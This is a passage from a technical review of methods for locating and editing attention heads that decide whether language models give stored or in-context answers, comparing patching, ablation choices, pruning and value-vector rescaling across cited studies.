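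The method still needs one patched run per head for each prompt. It can also find harmful heads, because a negative score means the head works against the answer in question. To favour the stored answer, Jin and colleagues removed such heads, choosing those with the lowest memory scores instead of looking for the strongest context heads.

### Relevance propagation

Kahardipraja, Achtibat and colleagues (2025), in *The Atlas of In-Context Learning*, score heads without a corrupted prompt. They use layer-wise relevance propagation, which distributes the answer's logit backwards, layer by layer, among the components that produced it. Their version for transformers works like a gradient calculation with modified rules for steps such as normalisation, where ordinary gradients become noisy. It needs one backward pass per prompt.

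They ran the model under two conditions. In the open-book condition, the prompt contains a passage with a false answer, and they trace the false answer back. In the closed-book condition there is no passage, and they trace the correct answer, keeping only questions the model gets right. For each head they add up the positive relevance over all positions and all numbers in its result, then subtract:

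D = average relevance for the false answer, open book − average relevance for the true answer, closed book

The 100 heads with the highest D are the context heads, and the 100 with the lowest are the memory heads. Each group is roughly 10% to 15% of the model's heads.

Keeping only positive relevance separates the two groups more cleanly, but the score then misses heads that suppress an answer, such as copy-suppression heads. The subtraction also gives a score of zero to heads that matter equally in both conditions. The memory part of the score is computed from prompts without false statements, so it identifies heads that help recall a fact. These may not be the heads that determine the answer when the prompt contradicts that fact.

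### How the corruption and the measure change the result

Patching detects only heads that respond to the difference between the two prompts. Replacing "London" with "Rome" can reveal heads that carry the in-context answer, and replacing "capital" with "currency" tests for heads that process the relation. Heads that only register that the answer should be a city would not stand out in the first comparison, even if they are important, because both answers are cities.

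*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) measured how much such choices matter. Zhang and Nanda used sentences like "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", which GPT-2 small should complete with "Mary". Earlier research had identified the heads involved, including three "name movers" that copy "Mary" to the output and two heads that lower the score of "Mary". Zhang and Nanda corrupted the second "John" by adding random noise to its starting vector or by replacing it with "Mary". They then restored the original output of one head at a time and counted a head as found if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average.

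With probability as the measure, adding noise identified none of the three name movers, and swapping the name identified one. Adding noise also identified both heads that lower Mary's score, while swapping the name identified only one of them. Corrupting the first two names instead allowed nearly every variant of the method to identify all three name movers.

Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise creates inputs unlike anything in training and so disrupts later heads too. On clean sentences, the name movers gave "Mary" an average attention weight of 0.58. With noise, they split their attention between "Mary" (0.26) and "John" (0.21). When a similar word was swapped in instead, they attended as usual, with the names' roles exchanged. The same concern applies to the causal tracing results of Meng and colleagues, who used noise. Their peak in the middle MLP layers of GPT-2 XL was two to five times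 higher with noise than with a swapped subject. Zhang and Nanda do not conclude that the noise results are wrong, and on some arithmetic tasks swapping gave the sharper peak. They recommend swapping in a similar word whenever possible. By that standard, the placeholder used by Jin and colleagues is questionable, since the model would rarely have seen a sentence about the capital of an unknown-word symbol.

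The choice of measure also affects which heads a search finds. The two heads that lower Mary's score are L10H7, the copy-suppression head, and L11H10. After the name swap, "Mary" had an average probability of only 0.03, so no head could reduce it by more than that. L11H10 reduced it by 0.022 and fell short of the threshold, although it was easy to detect using the logit difference. A search based on probability can therefore miss heads that suppress an answer, which may be among the most useful to remove in a knowledge conflict.

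The logit difference can rise when a patch merely damages the model. Patching is prone to this error because a corrupted run usually starts with a high probability on the wrong answer. Heimersheim and Nanda still trust the logit difference most, but advise computing several measures and checking each answer's score separately. They also note that adding 2 to a logit can raise the token's probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. Jin and colleagues' path-patching score uses probabilities, so prompts where the model gave the competing answers nearly equal probability probably count more.

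### Comparing selection rules

Zeng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time*, directly compare ways to choose heads. They study conflicts between instructions, such as a system message that asks for English and a user message that asks for French. They use direct logit attribution to measure how much each head draws from each message when the model produces its first token. They select a head if the user's instruction contributes more than the system's by some margin, then strengthen the value vectors of the system's instruction and weaken those of the user's. The table shows how often Llama-3.1-8B obeyed the system message, averaged over four types of prompt, and how often its output degenerated into repetition.

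| Heads changed | Obeyed the system message | Repetitive output |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.9% | not given |
| Chosen by direct logit attribution | 82.0% | 0.02% |
| Chosen by gradient | 82.4% | 0.02% |
| All | 83.0% | 0.29% |
| Random half | 61.6% | 0.35% |
| All except those chosen by attribution | 9.8% | 0.38% |

The last row is the best evidence that attribution finds the heads that matter, because changing all the others had almost no effect. Zeng and colleagues say that attribution matched or beat every alternative, but changing all heads was slightly more accurate on all four types of prompt, and the gradient rule was slightly more accurate on three. The benefit of selecting heads was a lower rate of repetitive output. Changing a random half of the heads also worked, which suggests that many heads contribute to the choice, so these results are not evidence that a single component controls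 it.

The gradient rule worked well for Zeng and colleagues and poorly for Jin and colleagues, but they used different versions of it. Zeng and colleagues kept the sign and scored each head separately for each word it attends to, while Jin and colleagues took an absolute value for the whole head. The tasks also differ. Zeng and colleagues put both instructions in the prompt, so the model doesn't have to recall anything, and the comparison provides little evidence about how to find memory heads.

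A random half is also an imprecise control because it may not contain the same number of heads as the chosen set. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) compares its chosen heads with an equal number of random heads from outside the circuit, patched at the same positions. It also patches the chosen heads with activations from a prompt that follows the same rule but uses different words, so any effect that remains can't depend on the particular words.

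*Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (Quirke, 2026) shows how a plausible score can mislead without such controls. Removing five selected heads from Qwen2.5-7B damaged its answers to questions about adding and subtracting clock times, and restoring the leading head's activations in the prompt repaired 82% of the damage. When Quirke moved the heads' activations from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt, the log-probability of the addition answer rose by 1.209, as one would expect if the heads carried the instruction to add. But activations from a control prompt that also asked for subtraction raised it by 1.338. The heads mattered for the task, but the patch moved general information about the prompt.

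### Choosing and testing on different prompts

Picking the best of several hundred heads favours those that happened to do well on the sample. If none of Pythia-1.4b's 384 heads had any real effect, and each had a 1% chance of looking useful, about four would look useful anyway. Choosing a scaling factor for each candidate gives it more chances to look useful by luck. Quirke cites evidence that patching scores based on a single input vary widely, so a ranking from a few prompts may not be repeatable. Results on the prompts used for selection therefore overstate how well the intervention will work on other prompts.

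Yu and colleagues chose heads and scaling factors on 200 prompts, then applied them to all of World Capitals. The full set appears to include the original 200, but they are too few to affect the total. More seriously, the prompts recombine the same countries and capitals, so most of the remaining prompts probably reuse countries or cities from the selection set. The test shows that the chosen settings work on new pairings, but it is much weaker evidence that they work on new facts, and they failed on COUNTERFACT. The selection set also excluded prompts to which the model had given neither answer.

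Jin and colleagues scored heads only on capitals and then tested them on official languages, countries and continents, so their results on these other relations are more informative than those on capitals. They used 200 separate development examples to choose what percentage of heads to remove. Kahardipraja and colleagues similarly scored heads on NQ-Swap, then reused them on TriviaQA, a separate set of trivia questions, and compared them with randomly chosen heads.

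Zeng and colleagues avoid part of the problem by selecting heads separately for each prompt. Their rule requires only knowing which words belong to which instruction, not whether the final output was correct. They still fix the strengthening and weakening factors in advance, and choosing those factors requires separate prompts.

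## Removing heads and replacing their output

The simplest way to test a chosen head is to remove it and see whether the answer changes. Later layers still receive something in place of its output, so the researcher has to choose a replacement. Most experiments on knowledge conflicts use zeros, which is the same as setting the scaling factor α to 0. Other replacements test different things, and two replacements can give different results for the same head.

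### What to put in a head's place

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, compare the main options and propose the last one in this table.

| Replacement | Name | What a large effect shows |
|---|---|---|
| Zeros | Zero ablation | The model relies on the head adding something |
| The head's average output over a set of prompts | Mean ablation | The model relies on how the output varies between those prompts |
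| The head's output on a randomly drawn prompt | Resample ablation | Information from the wrong prompt harms the answer |
| The head's output on a prompt that differs in one detail | Counterfactual ablation | The model relies on the head's response to that detail |
| A constant fitted to minimise the loss | Optimal ablation | The rest of the model needs information that only this head supplies |

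*Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a paper on attention heads in reasoning models, explains how the first two differ by splitting the output into two parts:

head output on a prompt = average output + deviation on this prompt

Zero ablation removes both the head's mean output and the deviation from it, while mean ablation removes only the deviation. Suppose a head processes two wordings of the Poland prompt, both naming London as the capital. The invented numbers below are Warsaw's logit minus London's, and the rest of the model contributes −2 to this difference for each wording.

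| Wording | Head adds | Intact model | Head set to zero | Head set to its average, +4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | +5 | +3 | −2 | +2 |
| Second | +3 | +1 | −2 | +2 |

Replacing the head's output with zeros changes the model's answer to London on both prompts, but replacing it with the average leaves the answer as Warsaw. The head therefore looks decisive in the first test and dispensable in the second. Both results are correct, because the answer depends on the head's constant contribution towards Warsaw but not on the small difference in its output between the two wordings.

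The result of mean ablation therefore depends on which prompts are averaged. If the prompts covered 200 countries, and a head promoted Warsaw for Poland and Paris for France, its average output would favour each capital only slightly. Mean ablation would then remove most of the head's push towards Warsaw, and the head would look important again.

Replacing a head's output with zero may also make later layers produce odd outputs for reasons unrelated to Poland. The head in the example always adds between 3 and 5, so those layers never received a zero from it during training and had no chance to learn a sensible response. Li and Janson distinguish deletion, the loss of information that the head carried, from spoofing, the harm done by the replacement itself. Spoofing can make the model treat the prompt as a different one, or as something unlike any text it was trained on. An average is usually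 closer to the head's normal values than zero is, but it can be abnormal too. If a head adds +4 on half of the prompts and −4 on the other half, its average is 0, which it never outputs.

Optimal ablation tries to keep spoofing to a minimum. It replaces the head output with a constant

a\* = the value of a that minimises the average loss when a replaces the head output on every prompt

where the loss measures how far the altered model's predictions move from the original ones. Li and Janson start from the average output and adjust it by gradient descent. In principle, no other replacement that ignores the prompt can do less damage. Drawing replacements at random gives the average damage over many constants, and the best constant does at least as well as that average. Any extra damage from zeros, averages or random prompts must then come from spoofing.

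Li and Janson found that the extra damage was large when they tested GPT-2 small on the sentences about John and Mary that Zhang and Nanda also used. For the median attention head or MLP block, optimal ablation did 11.1% as much damage as zero ablation, 33.0% as much as mean ablation and 17.7% as much as resample ablation. Its ranking of components had a rank correlation of 0.907 with the ranking from counterfactual ablation, compared with 0.590 for zero ablation. Ranking heads by zero ablation may therefore put the wrong ones at the top.

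However, this definition of spoofing includes effects that matter for control. In the Poland example, the fitted constant would be close to +4, so it would preserve the head's steady push, and the damage from zeroing the head would count as spoofing. Someone who wants the model to answer London would want to remove that push. Optimal ablation better measures what information a head supplies, but zero ablation may be more useful for control.

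Li and Janson also repeated Meng and colleagues' causal tracing on GPT-2 XL, but hid the subject with a fitted constant instead of noise. With the constant, restoring attention layers 30 to 34 at the last position recovered 42.6% of the lost probability, while the best window with noise recovered 20.2%. For windows centred on layers 15 to 23, average recovery fell from 7.0% with noise to 1.7% with the constant. Noise had made attention's contribution look more spread out across layers than it probably is. This supports looking for memory heads in late layers.

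Zero ablation remains common partly because it needs no reference prompts and because mean ablation can fail to distinguish one group of heads from another, as it often did in *Thinking Sparks!*. The paper treats a large effect from zero ablation only as evidence that the model needs those heads when the alternative is to remove them completely.

### Pruning heads on World Capitals

Jin and colleagues replaced the output of selected heads with zeros to control which answer a model gives. They call this pruning, although it leaves the weights unchanged. To favour stored answers, they pruned the heads that path patching had scored as working against those answers, which they call context heads. To favour in-context answers, they pruned memory heads. They tried pruning 1% to 15% of a model's heads and usually settled on 5%, which is 60 heads in GPT-2 XL.

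The experiments covered eight models with 1.3 to 13 billion parameters and used only capitals that each model could recall. Pruning context heads raised the average share of stored answers from 49.7% to 93.7%. Pruning memory heads raised the average share of in-context answers from 50.3% to 88.8%. Both shares are percentages of all prompts, including those that produced neither answer. The table gives averages over the eight models.

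| Method | Stored | In-context | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 49.7% | 50.3% | 0.0% |
| *To favour stored answers* | | | |
| Instruction in the prompt | 20.8% | 76.9% | 2.3% |
| Pruning, heads chosen by gradient | 72.1% | 16.1% | 11.8% |
| Pruning, heads chosen by path patching | 93.7% | 3.0% | 3.4% |
| *To favour in-context answers* | | | |
| Instruction in the prompt | 13.1% | 85.3% | 1.6% |
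| Context-aware decoding | 8.9% | 77.7% | 13.4% |
| Pruning, heads chosen by gradient | 35.0% | 55.5% | 9.5% |
| Pruning, heads chosen by path patching | 7.8% | 88.8% | 3.4% |
| Path patching plus instruction | 1.0% | 98.4% | 0.6% |

Pruning had its clearest advantage when the aim was a stored answer. When Jin and colleagues instead told the models to answer from "internal memory" and ignore the context, the share of stored answers fell by more than half. The models appear not to have been instruction-trained, so a current chat model might well follow the instruction. When the aim was an answer from the context, an instruction alone reached 85.3%, almost as much as pruning, and combining the two worked best. Context-aware decoding, which adjusts the output scores to give the context more influence, was less effective than the plain instruction.

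Results for some models were weaker than the averages. With its memory heads pruned, GPT-J gave the in-context answer to 99.3% of prompts, but GPT-2 XL did so for only 68.9% and still gave the stored answer to more than a quarter. Choosing heads by gradient was unreliable. In Pythia-12B, it reduced the share of in-context answers from 40.3% to 19.6% when the aim was to increase it.

Few outputs fell into the "neither" category, so pruning did not simply break the models. But Jin and colleagues do not report answer counts for pruning the same number of random heads. The gradient rows partly fill this gap, since they show that removing other plausible heads works less well.

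### Pruning with retrieved passages

Jin and colleagues also tested pruning on a more realistic task, using 1,000 questions from Natural Questions. Each prompt contained five retrieved passages, at least one of them relevant. For this task, they removed heads that hinder the use of context and measured recall, which is whether the output contains the correct answer.

| Method | GPT-2 XL | GPT-J | OPT-2.7B |
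|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 45.6 | 54.8 | 51.4 |
| Instruction | 47.6 | 57.4 | 54.1 |
| Pruning 3% of heads | 52.2 | 58.6 | 55.4 |
| Pruning 5% of heads | 49.4 | 56.3 | 54.0 |
| Pruning 3% plus instruction | 54.0 | 59.6 | 56.7 |

The reported average gain of 6.2% matches the last row of the table, so it includes the effect of the instruction. Pruning 3% of the heads without the instruction gained 4.8 points, and the instruction alone gained 2.4. Pruning 5%, the usual choice for the capitals, gained only 2.6 points, about the same as the instruction alone. These gains are much smaller than those on World Capitals, as expected, because a retrieved passage often agrees with what the model has learned, and making the model rely more on the context doesn't help if the passage is irrelevant or hard to understand.

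### Removing heads from Llama 3.1 8B

Kahardipraja and colleagues removed heads from Llama 3.1 8B, a newer, instruction-tuned model with 1,024 heads, again by replacing their outputs with zeros. They used relevance scores to identify context heads, which they removed in the open-book tests, and memory heads, which they removed in the closed-book tests. Removing 20 heads reduced recall by 13.86% to 63.84%, depending on the test, and removing 100 reduced it by 44.26% to 68.66%. Removing randomly chosen heads had hardly any effect. Removing 100 heads selected only by where their attention falls did about as much damage as removing 20 context heads.

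The memory heads were more specialised than the context heads. Without its memory heads, the model answered open-book questions almost as well as before, and on passages with a swapped name it gave the in-context answer slightly more often. Removing the context heads also harmed closed-book answers, for which there was no passage to read. Kahardipraja and colleagues attribute this to context heads that process the question itself, so removing context heads can remove part of the model's understanding of the question.

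They then used the same removals on conflict prompts from NQ-Swap. The table shows recall of the original answer as they removed more context heads, with closed-book recall for comparison.

| Context heads removed | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.5 | 12.0 | 13.3 |
| 20 | 24.1 | 35.6 | 27.7 |
| 40 | 24.3 | 37.3 | 23.5 |
| 60 | 35.1 | 37.6 | 20.3 |
| 80 | 33.1 | 45.0 | 14.6 |
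| 100 | 16.9 | 45.9 | 9.2 |
| Closed book, none removed | 51.6 | 46.3 | 44.6 |

These figures are lower than the 93.7% that Jin and colleagues reported, but they had excluded facts that the models did not know, so their possible maximum was much higher. Here, the models could not have recalled all of the answers. Mistral's closed-book recall, measured without any passage, is 46.3, and removing 100 context heads restored nearly all of that. Llama recovered at most about two-thirds of its closed-book recall, and Gemma recovered less.

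Removing more heads did not always help. Gemma did best with 20 removed, and with 100 it recalled fewer stored answers than the unaltered model. Recall may also depend on the lower-ranked heads, or the zeros may push later layers further from their normal inputs. Either way, users have to tune the number of heads for each model on separate prompts. Removing memory heads had the opposite effect, but a smaller one. With 100 removed, Llama's recall of the in-context answer rose from 68.7 to 76.4. Mistral's rose from 67.6 to a peak of 75.3 with 60 removed, then fell to 62.0 as more were removed.

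Recall alone gives an incomplete picture because removing context heads can stop a model from repeating a false passage without making it recall the correct fact. When an altered passage credited "Knockin' on Heaven's Door" to Jacques Cousteau, Llama without its context heads no longer repeated this, but it produced a vague sentence about the author of the lyrics instead of naming Bob Dylan. Another altered passage said that Carrie Underwood had enlarged the palace of Versailles. The intact model answered Louis XIII, and without its context heads it correctly answered Louis XIV.

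### Controls in a study of image–text conflict

*Causal Evidence for Attention Head Imbalance in Modality Conflict Hallucination* (Jiang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) makes the most careful use of controls, though on a related problem. It studies models that answer questions about pictures. Some questions assume something false, such as the presence of an object that isn't in the picture. The model can follow either the question or the picture, and the paper calls an answer that follows the false question a hallucination. Both sources are in the input, so the conflict doesn't involve stored knowledge, but the same experimental design would suit one that does.

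Using path patching on 256 training examples, Jiang and colleagues identified "driving" heads, which favour the false premise, and "resisting" heads, which oppose it. They then let five models answer 500 held-out cases under these conditions:

- with all heads intact
- without the driving heads
- without the resisting heads
- without equal numbers of both
- without a random set of heads as large as the driving set, averaged over five random draws

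Removing the driving heads reduced hallucination in all five models, and removing the resisting heads increased it. Removing random heads left the rate close to normal, and removing both groups gave rates between those from removing either one alone. General damage does not easily explain this pattern, because if removing any heads simply disrupted the model, removing the resisting heads should have shifted the answers in the same direction as removing the driving heads. The intermediate rates also show that the two groups still work against each other while the model generates text, when all the remaining heads can adjust to the removal.

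On the benchmark's test questions about objects, removing driving heads reduced hallucination from 69.0% to 42.9% in InternVL3-8B, but only from 30.5% to 25.9% in Qwen3-VL-8B. Resistance was concentrated in fewer heads than the push towards the false premise. On average, the top five resisting heads held 27.2% of the total resisting score, while the top five driving heads held 14.0% of the total driving score. An experiment that removed only a few heads could therefore find strong resistance but miss much of that push.

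To check how far the choice of heads depended on the sample, Jiang and colleagues also scored the heads on each half of the examples separately. On average, 79.6% of the top 30 driving heads and 64.7% of the top 30 resisting heads appeared in both lists. They replaced activations with zeros because averages made the generated text unstable. Averages are therefore not always safer when a model has to write several words in a row, though they look safer in theory.

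The controls still have gaps. The joint condition removed 30 heads from each group, but for three models the driving set used elsewhere had 47 to 64 heads, so the conditions are only roughly comparable. The random heads also came from any layer, whereas the selected heads were mostly in middle and late layers. A stricter control would also match the random heads to the selected ones by layer.

In *Start Making Sense(s)*, Rivière and Trott (2025) compared each target head with another from the same layer to study how small models distinguish the meanings of "lamb" in "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb". They set a head's query and key matrices to zero rather than removing its output, so the head still passed on value vectors but could no longer choose positions by their content. In Pythia-14M, disabling the target heads did clearly more harm than disabling the controls. In the larger Pythia-410M,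 the effect was about 30 times smaller, and in the last layers it was indistinguishable from that of the controls. Without matched controls, the remaining drop could have been mistaken for an effect specific to the target heads. The lack of a difference doesn't prove that those heads do nothing, since other heads may make up for their loss.

### Checking for damage to other abilities

Jin and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test how pruning affects a model's other abilities. A low share of "neither" answers on questions about capitals is reassuring only about similar questions.

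In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026) show that removing a few heads can have a narrow effect. They removed many sets of heads, measured accuracy each time, and used regression to estimate each head's contribution. Zeroing the five most important heads for mathematics in Llama 3.1 8B reduced accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, by 40.6 percentage points, but reduced the average of four general benchmarks by only 1.0 point. Accuracy also fell by 60.2 points on a separate arithmetic test that they had not used to choose the heads, so the effect was not limited to one set of problems.

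Part of this precision comes from how Bair and colleagues selected the heads. They first set aside what they call universal heads, which lie in the first two layers and affect many tasks. Zeroing one of these, L1H29, reduced Llama's accuracy by 81.3 points in mathematics, 63.4 in programming and 37.9 on the general benchmarks. Without this head, the model often repeated a sentence on mathematics problems and answered every question in one programming test with the same function for detecting prime numbers. A search for memory heads could easily pick up a universal head, because removing one also spoils factual answers.

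An average over several benchmarks can also hide damage. In the smaller Llama 3.2 models, zeroing a single head reduced accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, to the 25% expected from guessing, while the average of three other benchmarks hardly changed. The head matters for factual questions in a particular format, so a study of recall would need to detect this damage, which those three benchmarks alone would not have revealed.

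Random heads are a good control for the number of heads removed, but they don't show whether the selected ones serve one task in particular. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, propose a further comparison, the specificity gap:

specificity gap = drop on task A after removing A's components − average drop on task A after removing other tasks' components

They applied it to six tasks, including addition and science questions, in five models. For most of the tasks, removing the selected heads and MLP blocks did more harm than removing a random set with the same number of each. But removing the components selected for another task did almost as much harm as removing the task's own. The average specificity gap was only 0.7 or 5.4 points, depending on how they chose the components. Mean ablation led to the same conclusions.

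The main reason is that the different tasks relied on the same MLP blocks. In Llama-3.2-3B, 14 of the 17 components shared by all six tasks were MLP blocks, so the result casts less doubt on experiments that remove only attention heads. It still shows that a group of components can pass a random control merely by being generally important. For knowledge conflicts, the equivalent test would be to remove heads selected for another task, such as arithmetic, and see whether stored answers increase as much as they do when the context heads are removed.

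Even a perfectly specific head is useful, and removing it permanently loses that use. The context heads that Kahardipraja and colleagues identified help the model read true passages as well as false ones, so a model without them resists misinformation partly because it reads less well. Jiang and colleagues tried to limit this loss by removing driving heads only when a detector, trained on the activations of the resisting heads, predicted a conflict. On matching questions without a false premise, accuracy stayed within two points of the unaltered model in three of the five models. It fell by 4.7 points in InternVL3-8B and by 6.5 in LLaVA-7B, two of the models in which the intervention had reduced hallucination most.

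## Rescaling value vectors and editing the value matrix

Yu and colleagues scaled one attention head at a time by multiplying its value vectors by a factor α. Setting α to 0 removes the head, a value above 1 strengthens it, and a negative value reverses it. In Pythia-1.4b, applying a negative factor to a single head raised the share of in-context answers on World Capitals from 26% to 86.2%.

### Scaling one head in Pythia-1.4b

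Yu and colleagues tuned the factors on the same 200 prompts they used to choose the heads, drawn equally from ten bands of frequency in the training data. Scaling memory head 15.7 by α = −0.7 worked best for turning stored answers into in-context ones. Of the 100 prompts that had produced stored answers, 86 now produced in-context answers and none produced the stored answer.

The same setting worked almost as well on all 62,992 prompts.

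| | Stored | In-context | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 43% | 26% | 31% |
| Memory head 15.7 at α = −0.7 | 4% | 86.2% | 9.8% |

About a third of the 60-point gain came from the "neither" column, so the intervention did more than switch the model from one city to the other. (The paper's abstract gives the best result as 88%. The results section gives 86.2%, which agrees with the 60-point increase that the paper mentions elsewhere, so it is the safer figure.)

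Pushing the model towards its stored answers was much harder. Strengthening the memory head raised their share from 43% to about 50%, and reversing the context head gave a similarly small increase. Strengthening the context head raised the share of in-context answers by 12 points but lowered that of stored answers by about 20, so it must also have produced more outputs with neither city.

*Tracing Facts or just Copies?* reports that the share of stored answers never exceeded 20% when Yu and colleagues strengthened their memory head, but Yu and colleagues' own text gives 50%. The lower figure may come from the tuning sweep, where the model had initially given in-context answers to all the prompts for this direction.

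Yu and colleagues suggest that the reverse push is weak because MLP layers hold much of the stored knowledge, so changing attention alone is not enough. A simpler possible explanation is that a larger factor can only amplify what the head already carries. If the model never learned the capital of Akrotiri and Dhekelia, no factor will produce it.

Reversing the memory head also removed the effects of frequency. The model then gave in-context answers about equally often for common and rare countries and for famous and obscure cities. This may partly be a ceiling effect, since in-context answers were so frequent that there was little room for differences. Strengthening the context head left the frequency effects in place and hardly increased in-context answers when the false city was famous.

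### Reversing a head and removing it

A factor of −0.7 makes the head lower Warsaw's score where it used to raise it. If the head adds d to Warsaw's lead over London, and the rest of the model contributes r, then

logit difference = r + αd

ignoring any response from later layers. The invented numbers below show how removal and reversal can give different answers.

| Prompt | Rest of the model (r) | Head (d) | α = 1 | α = 0 | α = −0.7 |
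|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | −1 | +3 | +2, Warsaw | −1, London | −3.1, London |
| Second | +1 | +3 | +4, Warsaw | +1, Warsaw | −1.1, London |

On the first prompt, the model depends on the head for its stored answer, so removing the head changes the answer. On the second, the rest of the model also favours Warsaw, and only reversing the head produces London. The prompts on which reversal works can be any mixture of these two cases. The 86.2% therefore shows that head 15.7 can override the rest of the model, but not that it normally decides the answer.

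The result at α = 0 would help separate the two cases, but Yu and colleagues plot the whole sweep and give numbers only for the factor they selected. The formula allows a rough comparison of the direct effects. Going from α = 1 to −0.7 changes the logit difference by 1.7d, and removing the head accounts for d, or 59% of the change. The share is smaller in the other models they tested. Their appendix plots use −2.8 for the memory head in Pythia-2.8b and −6.8 for the one in GPT-2 XL, where removal would account for only 26% and 13% of the direct change. At −6.8, the head adds a vector pointing the opposite way at almost seven times its normal size, an input that later layers never received from this head during training.

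Yu and colleagues compared candidate heads with one another but report no test that scaled randomly chosen heads by the same factors. The missing test is a minor problem at −0.7, because few outputs fell into the "neither" category. It matters more at −6.8, because a vector that large could disturb the model regardless of which head it came from.

### A change in the wording of the answer

Reversing the head also changed how the model phrased its replies. The number of outputs beginning with "The capital of [country] is" rose from 7,961 to 57,440, or 91% of all prompts, and 92% of those 57,440 contained the in-context city. Nearly all the in-context answers therefore repeated the false statement from the prompt.

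The outputs that named neither city also changed. In 77% of them, the unaltered model had just repeated the country, as in "Antigua and Barbuda is the capital of Antigua and Barbuda". The paper says that 83% of these changed to the stored answer after the intervention, but "stored" must be a mistake for "in-context", because 83% would be about 12,500 prompts and only about 2,500 gave the stored answer afterwards.

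Yu and colleagues suggest that turning down the memory head makes the model attend to the prompt more and copy from it. The wording of the replies suggests a more specific explanation. If the head raises the scores of place names in general, reversing it would make the model less likely to start its reply with "Antigua" or "Warsaw" and more likely to start with "The". Once the model has written "The capital of Poland is", it is repeating the first sentence of the prompt, and any induction head will favour "London" as the next word. In that case the head partly controls how the reply begins, and ordinary copying then supplies the false city. A simple control would be to give the unaltered model those opening words and count how often it finishes with the false city.

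### Edits that give the same result

Yu and colleagues scaled value vectors, but the same multiplication could take place at several other points in the head. Including the constant term b_V that GPT-2 and Pythia add to their value vectors, the head output is

output_i = W_O Σ_j A_ij (W_V x_j + b_V)

Everything in this formula after the attention weights is linear, so a factor α can move freely from one place to another. These edits all multiply the head output by α at every position:

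- multiplying all of the head's value vectors by α
- multiplying W_V and b_V by α
- multiplying the head's slice of the output matrix, W_O, by α
- multiplying the head output itself by α

Scaling all the attention weights after the softmax would do the same, though they would no longer sum to one. Scaling the queries or keys would not, because that changes the inputs to the softmax, and so which positions the head reads from.

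The bias is easy to forget. If someone scales W_V but leaves b_V alone, the head outputs

α W_O Σ_j A_ij W_V x_j + W_O b_V

because the attention weights sum to one. The result differs from the intended one by (1 − α) W_O b_V, the same vector for every prompt and position. The attention block's output bias is a separate term that belongs to the layer as a whole, so it should stay as it is.

The equivalence also requires the edits to cover the same positions. Scaling all the value vectors changes what the head adds at every position, and later layers can carry those changes to the last position. Scaling the head output only at the last position leaves its output at earlier positions unchanged. *Tracing Facts or just Copies?* notes that Yu and colleagues do not specify which positions they scaled, and infers from their results that they scaled all of them.

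These equivalences mean that a run-time intervention and a weight edit can make the model compute the same function. Multiplying head 15.7's value vectors by −0.7 at run time leaves the stored weights unchanged, so an operator can turn the intervention off for the next prompt. Multiplying the head's value matrix and bias by −0.7 and saving the model produces identical answers, but the change applies to every later prompt.

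### Scaling the value vector of one position

A researcher can also scale a single value vector, such as the one at "London", and leave the others alone. Every later position that reads from London then receives a changed vector. If London is at position j, the head output changes by

change in output_i = (α − 1) A_ij W_O v_j

for position j itself and every position after it.

Scaling one value vector is equivalent to scaling a whole column of the attention matrix, whereas scaling one attention weight changes a single entry. Suppose the last colon and the question mark before it both attend to London. Setting London's value vector to zero removes London's contribution to the head's output at both positions. Setting only the colon's attention weight on London to zero leaves the question mark unaffected, and a later head could still copy London's name from there to the colon. The two interventions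 have the same effect on the prediction at the colon only when no other position attends to London, or when nothing later uses what the other positions received from it.

### Value matrices that several heads share

In Llama 3.1 8B, scaling a value matrix affects the four attention heads that share it. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), the 8B model has 32 attention heads per layer but only 8 sets of keys and values. Eight heads share each value matrix in the 70B model, and sixteen do in the 405B model. Each head still has its own queries, and therefore its own attention weights, as well as its own slice of the output matrix.

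When four heads share a value matrix, multiplying it by −0.7 reverses the sign of all four heads' outputs. If one is a memory head and another a context head, their reversals push the answer in opposite directions. Scaling only the chosen head's output, or its slice of W_O, avoids this because no other head uses them. Some software makes a separate copy of the value vectors for each head, and scaling only the chosen head's copy also works.

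More complicated edits can sometimes be made in the output matrix as well. Instead of replacing W_V by M W_V for one head, where M is a small matrix that recombines the entries of the value vector, a researcher can replace the head's output slice W_O by W_O M. This has the same effect on that head and leaves the other three heads unchanged. But if W_V discards a feature of the residual stream, no change to W_O can bring it back. An edit that adds such a feature has to change W_V, which affects every head in the group.

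Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Patching*, faced the same difficulty when they tried to find which weights fine-tuning had changed to make a model follow instructions. They copied one component's weights at a time from the fine-tuned model into the original and measured how much this restored the internal state associated with an instruction. For each attention head they copied only the query and output weights, because several heads might share the same key and value matrices. This keeps the test specific to one head but cannot detect a change fine-tuning made to the value matrix.

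### How much of the model the intervention changes

Yu and colleagues describe scaling one head in Pythia-1.4b as similar to modifying 0.00001% of its parameters. That would be about 140 parameters, close to the 128 numbers in one of the head's value vectors. But those numbers are activations, which the model computes anew at every position, not parameters. The head's value matrix has 2,048 × 128 = 262,144 weights, or about 0.02% of the model, which is still small but nearly 2,000 times the paper's figure.

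We can infer little from either percentage about how narrow the effect is. The intervention changed the opening words of most replies, and rescaling a layer's normalisation by a single factor could presumably change the output even more. The 0.02% is mainly useful for comparison with other weight edits.

### Reading the directions a head writes

Scaling by α changes only the size or sign of the head output, not its content. To edit the content, a researcher needs to know what the matrices encode. Single entries of W_V do not help much, because they have no fixed meaning. Multiplying W_V on the left by any invertible 128 × 128 matrix and W_O on the right by its inverse can change the entries of both matrices, but the head behaves identically. Only the product W_O W_V determines how the head transforms the vectors it attends to.

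Singular value decomposition splits this product into simple parts:

W_O W_V = s_1 u_1 r_1ᵀ + s_2 u_2 r_2ᵀ + …

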